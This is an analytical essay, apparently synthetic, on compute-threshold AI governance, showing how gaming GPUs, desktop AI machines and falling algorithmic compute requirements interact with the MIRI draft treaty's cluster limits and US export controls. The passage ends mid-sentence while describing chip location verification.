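# Governance options when consumer hardware falls inside AI chip concentration thresholds

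## Chip thresholds and how personal devices come to fall inside them

A tool-only AI regime is a set of rules that permits AI tools and narrow systems but forbids training more general or more autonomous ones. Researchers have proposed several such regimes, and no government has adopted one. The proposals would mostly limit the computation a developer may use to train a single model, and governments would enforce the limit by tracking the specialised chips that do the computing. Most of those chips are in data centers, but the graphics card in a gaming computer does the same kind of arithmetic. Each generation of cards is faster than the one before, so a rule based on chip speed can come to cover privately owned gaming computers.

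### Why such a regime counts chips

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties Tool AI, and he would let people keep building them. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players but lacks generality because it only plays Go. A small language model lacks high intelligence, since it can talk about anything but does nothing especially well. For systems that combine all three properties, Aguirre proposes strict liability, licensing and, as a backstop, hard caps of 10^27 FLOP in total for a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it.

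A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind used in neural networks. Training caps limit the total FLOP spent on a training run, which measures the run's size. Rules about chips concern FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second (312 TFLOP/s), or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

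A regulator would presumably rather limit capability directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until someone has trained it. Developers can estimate the FLOP count before training, and Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's code. The count is also hard to cheat, since a developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. Yet Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for risk and recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A tool-only regime relies far more heavily on the count, because it uses it to prohibit models rather than to select them for review.

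Enforcement then moves from operations to chips because inspectors can find chips. Software can be copied across borders for free, whereas AI chips are expensive and come from a very short supply chain. Aguirre notes that ASML builds the machines that etch them and TSMC manufactures the vast majority. He concludes that a cap requires a handful of large companies to cooperate but does not require intrusive surveillance of the public.

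Regulators also have reason to act at the training stage because training a model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) to train, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, restrictions have to cover every small cluster that can run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. The regimes discussed here are therefore designed to work before such a model exists, and as long as they succeed, they can leave inference, the running of finished models, largely alone.

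### A draft agreement and its line at 16 chips

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without restriction, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and prohibit anything larger. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

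These numbers are low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier in 2025, took roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered both. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only from 10^25 FLOP, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the draft's. In a companion post, MIRI defends the choice by comparing governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model takes, so the drafters set the ban below the frontier at the time, which they judged not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

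To enforce the FLOP limits the drafters need a common measure for very different chips. Chips handle numbers of different lengths, chiefly 16 bits (a format known as FP16) and 8 bits (FP8), and typically work about twice as fast on numbers half as long. US export rules even this out with a score called Total Processing Performance, or TPP. *Article II* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, which hosts a treaty version of the draft alongside the 2025 book of that name, gives the formula:

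TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. It excludes sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip work when the data contain many zeros. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that are doubled by sparsity.

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, performs 990 TFLOP/s in FP16. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,840, which is one H100-equivalent, whatever chips supply it. Under the draft, any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP) is a covered chip cluster, which the owner must declare and place in a monitored facility. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, which the drafters compare to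 ordinary cloud computing.

Why 16? The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website begin with a sum. An H100 performs about 1,980 TFLOP/s in FP8, twice its FP16 rate. The drafters assume FP8 and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 1,980 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

and at that speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, or two years. In FP16 both times would double. So somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could cross the monitoring threshold in about a week without anyone noticing, and the drafters accept this. Reaching the prohibited level would take that person two years of continuous running, which they call somewhat impractical. They think that whatever people can train on 16 chips in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided that the draft's ban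 on AI research holds as well.

The chip threshold also takes into account what ordinary people can afford. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. The drafters say that nobody would exceed it by "having a few old gaming consoles laying around." Hobbyists have a similar margin under the 10^22 FLOP threshold. One top gaming card running continuously in FP8 at half its peak speed would take about nine months to reach it.

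The last consideration is enforcement, and it is the least comfortable. The drafters think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. MIRI's companion post concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and adds only that somebody might notice a run that lasted two years. At this size the regime would depend on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. Yet the drafters also foresee that the threshold may have to come down, for instance to 8. (The book itself treats 8 as the clearly safe limit, so 16 is already a concession.)

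Under a less strict rule than the one for clusters, governments would make "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above 1 H100-equivalent, so that nobody secretly assembles a cluster from loose chips. The drafters considered formal registration of every such chip and sale but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once officials have catalogued the clusters.

### Fast cards, large collections and pooled machines

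A personal device can become relevant to rules based on chip thresholds in four ways, each of which calls for a different kind of response. A single chip can become fast enough to cross a per-chip threshold. One owner can collect enough devices to make a cluster. Many owners can pool their devices over the internet. Regulators can also lower the threshold because better training methods have made small amounts of computing more dangerous, which brings unchanged devices under the rules.

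Take the single chip first. The RTX 5090 is the top card in Nvidia's GeForce 50 series for gamers, and NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion AI operations a second. Set against the H100's 990, that looks like more than three data-center chips in one gaming computer. It is nothing of the sort. The advertised figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes sparsity. According to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, the card performs 419 TFLOP/s in FP16 without sparsity. The conversion is then short:

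419 × 16 = 6,704 TPP, and 6,704 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 0.42 H100-equivalents

The 8-bit figure, 838 × 8, gives the same TPP. Two of these cards come to 0.85 H100-equivalents and three come to 1.27, which passes the 1 H100-equivalent line. A covered chip cluster takes at least thirty-eight cards. A regulator who took the advertised number at face value would overstate the card's capacity eightfold.

No single gaming card crosses the threshold today, but the margin is only a little over a factor of two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If gaming cards improved at that pace and their price stayed the same, one would pass 1 H100-equivalent in about 3.3 years. This estimate is rough because Nvidia and its competitors decide how much of their progress to put into gaming products.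 Aguirre lists the same problem as a drawback of his own scheme, which would cover smaller and smaller clusters, "or even individual GPUs", as hardware gets faster.

In this case a product has changed, so the people who set the threshold or design the chip should respond. Regulators can change the per-chip threshold, exempt consumer goods, or require manufacturers to design the card differently. Pursuing the buyer would make little sense, because the buyer has only replaced an old card.

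Whether gaming cards reach the cluster threshold depends on how many a buyer brings together. Hardly any gamer owns 38 of these cards, which together would draw about 22 kilowatts. But the draft's definition does not depend on who owns the chips or what they use them for. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections of more than 25 Gbit/s join them, or if someone networks them to work together. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Read literally, the definition could cover an esports arena or a university computer lab with 38 high-end gaming machines, even if nobody there has ever trained a model.

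Whether a personal device counts toward a chip threshold depends on the definition of an AI chip, which the draft leaves open. The draft describes AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, lists GPUs among them, and adds hardware that "can be effectively repurposed" for AI. It states that an annex would have to define the term more precisely, and much of the effect on private owners depends on that annex.

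Moving the per-chip threshold does not help with clusters, because every chip in the arena is below it. The rules have to cover possession instead, with owners declaring large collections, retailers reporting bulk orders, and officials able to check what a collection is for. The sales rule is also ambiguous. If "sales in excess of 1 H100-equivalent" refers to the whole order rather than the individual chip, the rule already covers someone who buys three gaming cards at once.

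Distributed training can get around both kinds of rule, because many machines train one model over ordinary networks while each participant stays within every limit that applies to them. Regulators therefore need to detect the joint operation. Barnett suggests a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic, or intelligence work, but warns that competent adversaries might evade the traffic monitoring. An April 2026 MIRI post also discusses how to catch illicit distributed training during a pause.

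### The threshold that falls by itself

Finally, algorithmic progress can bring a personal device inside a threshold with no new device and no action by the owner. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given AI capability. Scher and colleagues write that, under their own scheme, if this requirement drops threefold each year, the cluster size that governments must monitor also drops threefold each year, and eventually "widespread consumer computers" become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

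The arithmetic is simple. Suppose regulators want to be sure that no undeclared cluster can produce a dangerous model within some fixed time, such as two years. The largest cluster they can tolerate is then proportional to the FLOP that the model needs. If that requirement falls by a factor g every year, a limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents stands at 16/g^t after t years. It reaches 1 when g^t = 16, which gives

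t = ln(16) / ln(g)

Sixteen is 2⁴, so this equals four halvings of the compute requirement. The result depends on g, and published estimates of g differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute required therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most authors round to 3. Four halvings would take 1.5 years at the fast end of the interval and almost five at the slow end. The *International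 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which fits this interval.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods add as much capability each year as a sixfold increase in training compute. They place 179 models on a single capability scale and attribute to better methods whatever rise in capability training compute doesn't explain. In their model, capability equals k times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which they could estimate only from three families of Llama models, twelve models in all. The yearly gain comes out at 4 with one family and 20 with another, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models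 with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The figure of 60 is the outlier, and it measures something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. It takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each score on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, fits a line through those that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimated rates range from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000. Their weighted average is 57, which the title rounds up, and their median is 16.

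Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Its training used roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

In the comments under the full *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* post, one reader thought the huge spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44, with the median still at 16, and the reader withdrew the point about those two models. Other doubts remain. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also shift some compute from training to inference, so their training compute understates the compute needed to use them. Scher expected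 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, and even the critical reader agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | What it measures | 16 falls to 8 | 16 falls to 1 | 16 falls to 0.42 (one RTX 5090) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 8 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 6× | Capability at the frontier, all benchmarks combined (Ho and colleagues) | 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
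| 20× | Catch-up, the author's own expectation (MIRI) | 3 months | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average for 2023–2025 (MIRI) | 2 months | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |

The last column holds the gaming card fixed at today's speed, so faster cards would shorten those times a little further.

Which row applies depends on what regulators fear. If they worry that someone will reproduce at home a capability that a laboratory already has, the catch-up rates apply. Catch-up includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation remains possible as long as people may use existing models, as the MIRI draft allows. If regulators worry about a capability that no model has yet, the slower frontier rates are the better guide.

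All four rows are also in doubt because they apply progress measured mostly on large training runs to very small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that algorithmic progress has so far been largely biased toward large scales, meaning that many new methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. If so, home hardware would gain less than the formula implies. The paper adds that a long-term limit on compute, which a training cap creates, might push researchers toward methods for small runs.

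*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. This is compatible with the previous finding, because cheap machines quickly get good at what was impressive a few years ago but may still be far from the frontier. The question for a tool-only regime is whether the dangerous level of capability will by then count as modest.

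In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure is still a hundred times the MIRI draft's ban, and 16 H100s would need two centuries to reach it. But the gap would close in 4.2 years at 3× progress a year, in 2.6 years at 6× and in little more than one year at 60×. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10^26 FLOP even after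 a threefold gain from methods new in 2026.

Neither the owner nor the manufacturer causes the threshold to fall, so the response has to address the progress that does. The MIRI draft's ban on research that makes general AI more capable is meant to do this. It would bring g closer to 1 and lengthen every time in the table. The drafters also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own. Another invention of that size would lower a limit of 16 to about 2.

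A training cap might also slow progress without any research ban. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, a ban that covered only algorithms would miss the main cause. The MIRI drafters seem to have allowed for this, since their list of methods used to create frontier models includes data curation.

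Regulators could also decline to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that there are reasons to raise compute thresholds as well as lower them, because greater efficiency lets more actors with few resources reach any fixed threshold, and the burden on them grows. But a limit that stays at 16 becomes less effective over time. A dangerous training run that takes 16 H100s two years when the agreement begins would take them eight months after one year of 3× progress and under three months after two years. With 60× progress, it would take twelve days after the first year. According to Barnett, if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would likely become infeasible.

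## Redrawing the threshold to leave consumer products out

If gaming cards pass 1 H100-equivalent in a few years, regulators could change the rule to exclude them. This is the mildest response available, because no manufacturer has to redesign a chip and no owner has to register one. Regulators could exempt products by purpose, so that chips sold for games would not count however fast they are. They could raise the threshold. Or they could keep the threshold and add another measure, such as memory or network speed, that separates home hardware from data-center hardware more clearly. The United States has tried all three in its export controls, with mixed results.

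### How US export rules treat a fast gaming card

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricts AI chips mainly to keep them from China. It has had to distinguish gaming hardware from AI hardware, as a tool-only regime would, though it does not regulate what Americans keep at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the definition, which covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 0.3 H100-equivalents. It also covers slower chips, down to a TPP of 1,600, if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is high enough. The density test keeps buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips.

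A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside the definition if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. This exempts Nvidia's RTX 5080, the second-fastest card in its current gaming range. At 4,800 or above, such a chip is controlled, but the exporter can use an easier procedure. This applies to the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of 6,704. As of the end of 2025, the regulations let an exporter send such a card to most countries with a written purchase order. For China, the exporter must notify the bureau 25 days ahead, and the bureau can then require a full license.

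In that notice, the exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security the chip's speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast data move between the chip and its memory), and a data sheet that shows how the maker markets it. The exporter must also state whether the cards will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the total TPP of the finished cluster. The Bureau can therefore scrutinize cards bound for a large cluster even if one of them in a single computer would be harmless.

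A gaming computer has the same export-control status as the card inside it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a commenter asked the bureau to exclude civilian computers that contain only one controlled chip. The bureau refused because exporters could then evade the controls by shipping chips inside computers.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, and adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a measure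 against remote access and does not mention gaming cards.

### Chips made to fit the line

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends keeping the purpose test, even though it looks easy to evade because a company can market a chip only for gaming. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* argues that precise technical definitions are worse, because chip designers will tune their products to pass them, and that nobody has yet proposed a definition that withstands this. IAPS would keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips "for now" and replace it once someone finds a good technical test. In the meantime, it recommends that the bureau deny the easier procedure to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI work.

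Nvidia's sales in China show the tuning at work. The RTX 4090, its top gaming card of the previous generation, was above the 4,800 line, so Nvidia brought out a slightly slower RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It did the same with the next generation. Nvidia advertised 3,352 trillion AI operations a second for the ordinary RTX 5090 and 2,375 for the Chinese RTX 5090D. The same conversion that gives the ordinary card its TPP of 6,704 gives the Chinese one

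2,375 ÷ 8 × 16 = 4,750 TPP

which is fifty points under the line. A user on a Chinese hardware forum also reported that the card locked itself after three seconds of certain workloads and refused to work alongside other cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*.

One Nvidia gaming card went through two redesigns and two bans in about a year and a half. The first redesign, the RTX 5090D, met the US threshold, but the US government tightened its restrictions again in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that Nvidia could no longer sell the card there. Nvidia then released the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that Chinese customs refused to let that version in in May 2026.

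This sort of tuning might not be a problem for a tool-only regime. The 5090D has 29 percent less AI computing power than the original, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times thinks most people gaming at 4K would not notice the downgrade in the second version, though hobbyists training AI at home would. But the maker cuts performance only as far as the threshold requires, and it has a strong incentive to leave anything regulators don't measure at full strength.

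US officials have found two partial answers. The first puts the burden of proof on the supply chain. A chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centers unless an approved or authorized designer attests to its performance or the factory can show that the chip has few enough transistors. The second is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which since January 2026 has let the bureau consider exports of much faster chips to China case by case. These chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the product must already be on sale in the United States. The last condition effectively rules out models made only for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules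 to China*. A tool-only regime could borrow both the laboratory testing and the domestic-sale condition, although a threshold that applies to every country leaves no foreign market to compare with.

Performance tests also cover chips that nobody meant to control. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that US controls already covered 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors. These are central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run every computer. They exceed the threshold because designers now build in units for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, so that customers can run models without a separate AI chip. CSET expects a growing share of such processors to exceed the threshold.

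An exemption for consumer products does not cover these chips, because their makers market them for data centers, where most of them do everyday work. CSET adds that manufacturers seldom publish the figure needed to calculate TPP, so a company has to work it out and choose, for instance, between a processor's normal and boosted clock speeds. Regulators who want to exclude ordinary computers would need an explicit rule for CPUs and would have to revisit it as laptop processors acquire the same units.

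### The supercomputer threshold of the 1990s

Raising the threshold has the longest record. In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required export licenses for fast machines. From January 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. The third tier had about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia. Sales there needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers.

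This too was partly a purpose test, and it soon failed. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers without a license to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and by delaying any increase in that threshold by 180 days.

The Power Mac G4, which Apple launched on 31 August 1999, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had announced higher limits in July, but the 180-day wait before they took effect had not ended, so Apple could not ship the G4 to some fifty countries without first notifying the government. Apple used the restriction in a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the computer. In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put the PlayStation 2 under export control, saying that its graphics processing could help guide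 missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of the consoles out of the country needed permission, so travellers could take only one console, which cost 39,800 yen, without it.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers, third tier (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers, third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
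| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in the third tier rose 95-fold between 1996 and 2002, more than doubling each year on average. Each increase ended the license requirement for machines below the new limit, except for buyers working on nuclear weapons, who still needed a license at any speed. Keeping the old limit would have preserved less control than it seems, because by then engineers could link cheap personal computers into clusters that matched the restricted machines. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops and set new levels, which also rose. A commenter on the 2023 chip rules mentions a level that was about to rise from 29 to 70.

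The policy was tolerable because its aim was to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, and a limit that rises with the market still keeps the best machines from them. The same 2023 comments quote Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, describing it as a "sliding scale" that kept America a couple of generations ahead. A tool-only regime aims to prevent training runs of a certain size, regardless of who is ahead. Algorithmic progress makes the dangerous size smaller each year, while a threshold that follows consumer products rises.

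Raising the threshold for monitoring chip sales would weaken oversight far less than raising the limit on cluster size. Suppose regulators raise the sales threshold from 1 to 2 H100-equivalents. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, gaming cards would reach the threshold about 2.6 years later (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Someone secretly collecting 16 H100-equivalents could do it with eight unmonitored chips instead of sixteen, which is a modest loss of oversight. Raising the cluster limit from 16 to 32 H100-equivalents would halve the time an undeclared cluster needs for a prohibited run, as much as seven and a half months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would. Regulators don't need to raise the cluster limit to spare gamers, since no ordinary gamer owns anything near 16 H100-equivalents.

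### Adding memory to the definition

MIRI's draft agreement already contained a second measure, a limit of 25 Gbit/s on the links between chips. It set the limit below the speed of links between AI servers but above that of almost any home internet connection, so that households would never form a cluster by accident.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap left by the same choice. An evader could hide thousands of GPUs in small sites, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and link them through distributed training. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who found one site would see only a small, apparently legal cluster, and its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

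MIRI's remedy was to count memory as well as speed. A set of chips is now a covered chip cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is 16 times the 80 GB of an H100. Memory matters because each site has to hold the model, or its share of the model, while it calculates. Sites with more memory can handle larger models, so an evader needs fewer of them. Under the old definition, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed. AMD's MI325X, for example, has a TPP of 20,800 and 256 GB of memory. The old limit of 253,440 TPP allowed twelve at one site, with 3,072 GB in total, while the new limit allows five.

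MIRI reports that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales. The number of sites matters more than the money, because a government that badly wanted such a model could pay double, but it would also have to run tens of thousands of sites, send technicians to each, and keep all those technicians from talking.

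For private owners, what counts is which limit they would reach first.

| Device | TPP | Memory | Most units allowed by computing power | Most units allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X (data center) | 20,800 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 |
| Nvidia H200 (data center) | 15,832 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,704 | 32 GB | 37 | 40 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (desktop AI machine) | about 2,000 | 128 GB | 126 | 10 |
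| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, largest memory | about 900 | 512 GB | about 280 | 2 |

The memory limit adds no restriction for gamers, because gaming cards have little memory for their speed. Someone collecting RTX 5090s would reach the computing limit first, at the thirty-eighth card. The memory limit does affect machines built to hold large models. Three Mac Studios in one room have 1,536 GB of memory and would form a covered chip cluster, although together they have less than a fifth of the computing power of one H100. Enthusiasts do link such machines, mostly to run open models too large for a single computer, and the regimes discussed here are meant to leave such inference largely alone.

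Which consumer products the memory test covers depends largely on the meaning of "accelerator memory". MIRI's definition uses that term, but its explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive stacked kind that data-center chips use. If only high-bandwidth memory counts, the Macs, the DGX Spark and every gaming card fall outside the test. If all memory that the AI part of a chip can use counts, the Macs are included, because Apple's processors share one pool of memory between general and graphics work.

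The narrow reading would burden owners less, but designers could get around it by fitting chips with large amounts of ordinary memory. CSET similarly notes that the rules for chip factories treat high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and therefore miss most CPUs. Memory can also change after the sale. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops fitting gaming cards with upgraded memory chips to make them better at AI.

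Regulators could solve most of this problem by applying the memory limit only to sets of chips with more than, say, 2 H100-equivalents of computing power. Three Mac Studios or eleven DGX Sparks would then be exempt. An evader could use sites below that floor, but each would have at most an eighth of the computing power that the draft allows an undeclared site, so the evader would need even more sites.

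### Where desktop AI machines belong

The DGX Spark is a small personal computer that Nvidia sells to developers for running and adapting AI models. Whether a purpose test exempts it depends on the wording. The test in the US rules is whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centers, which is presumably not the case for a desktop box with a TPP of about 2,000. The test in the MIRI draft is whether a chip is designed primarily for AI, so it certainly covers the Spark.

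The wording about AI fits a tool-only regime better, because a machine's location is a poor guide to what it can train. But that wording puts a developer's desktop in the same class as a server. The consequences are mild as long as duties depend on quantity, not class. One Spark counts as an AI chip under the draft but falls far below the thresholds for a covered chip cluster and for monitoring sales. Larger desktop machines warrant more attention. Nvidia's DGX Station puts a current data-center chip into a workstation case and exceeds 1 H100-equivalent on its own. Exempting it as a desktop machine would defeat the purpose of monitoring sales.

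### Exempt owners and uncounted computing power

An exemption takes owners out of the regime but leaves their computing power unchanged. At the launch price of $1,999, the 38 RTX 5090s needed to form a covered chip cluster cost about $76,000, compared with roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards are generally three to six times more cost-effective than data-center chips in theoretical performance, though it also estimated that data-center chips were about three times faster at training large models in 2025. Consumer hardware can be combined at scale, as the US Air Force Research Laboratory did in 2010 when it linked 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles into a supercomputer.

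A partial solution is to exempt sales of consumer cards but count the cards once they are collected in one place. A shop could sell gaming cards without reporting them, but thirty-eight of them in one warehouse would still be a covered chip cluster. The US notice for exports to China already takes roughly this approach in its questions about the finished cluster. A blanket exemption for the product would let anyone legally fill a data center with gaming cards, and IAPS has simulated a buyer stockpiling consumer cards by the hundred thousand. Counting collections still depends on finding them, and the drafters doubt that intelligence services can find small ones.

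Defenders of an exemption can reply that it gives policymakers time. Data-center chips have been improving faster than gaming cards, and IAPS expects their lead in training large models to grow from about three times to about five by 2035. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to maintain that lead, since a gaming card that trained models well would undercut their most profitable products. But that reason could weaken under a tool-only regime. IAPS warns that the trend might reverse if consumer cards became the only way to sell into China's AI market, and a worldwide cap on training would shrink the data-center market everywhere.

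Regulators would also have little time to act. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 20-fold each year, as Scher expects, a single RTX 5090 will in 14 months be able to do what regulators now allow 16 H100s to do. If a legislature needed 180 days to change the threshold, as Congress did in 1999, the wait would take up more than a third of that period.

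## Building control features into consumer chips

Exempting gaming cards leaves their computing power outside the regime. Regulators could instead let people buy fast cards and require manufacturers to build controls into them. Researchers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that report, limit or authorise what the chip does. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also count features in network cards and switches, and they note that some mechanisms need no new silicon. A firmware update can use security features that data-center chips already have, such as secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware that its maker has signed, and the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's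 owner cannot look into.

Nearly all of these features depend on pairs of cryptographic keys, in which a private key creates signatures and a public key checks them. A chip with its own private key can prove its identity. An authority can sign orders with its private key, and chips carrying the matching public key will reject orders signed by anyone else.

### How each feature works

Location verification is the closest to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet, the chip signs the number with its private key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

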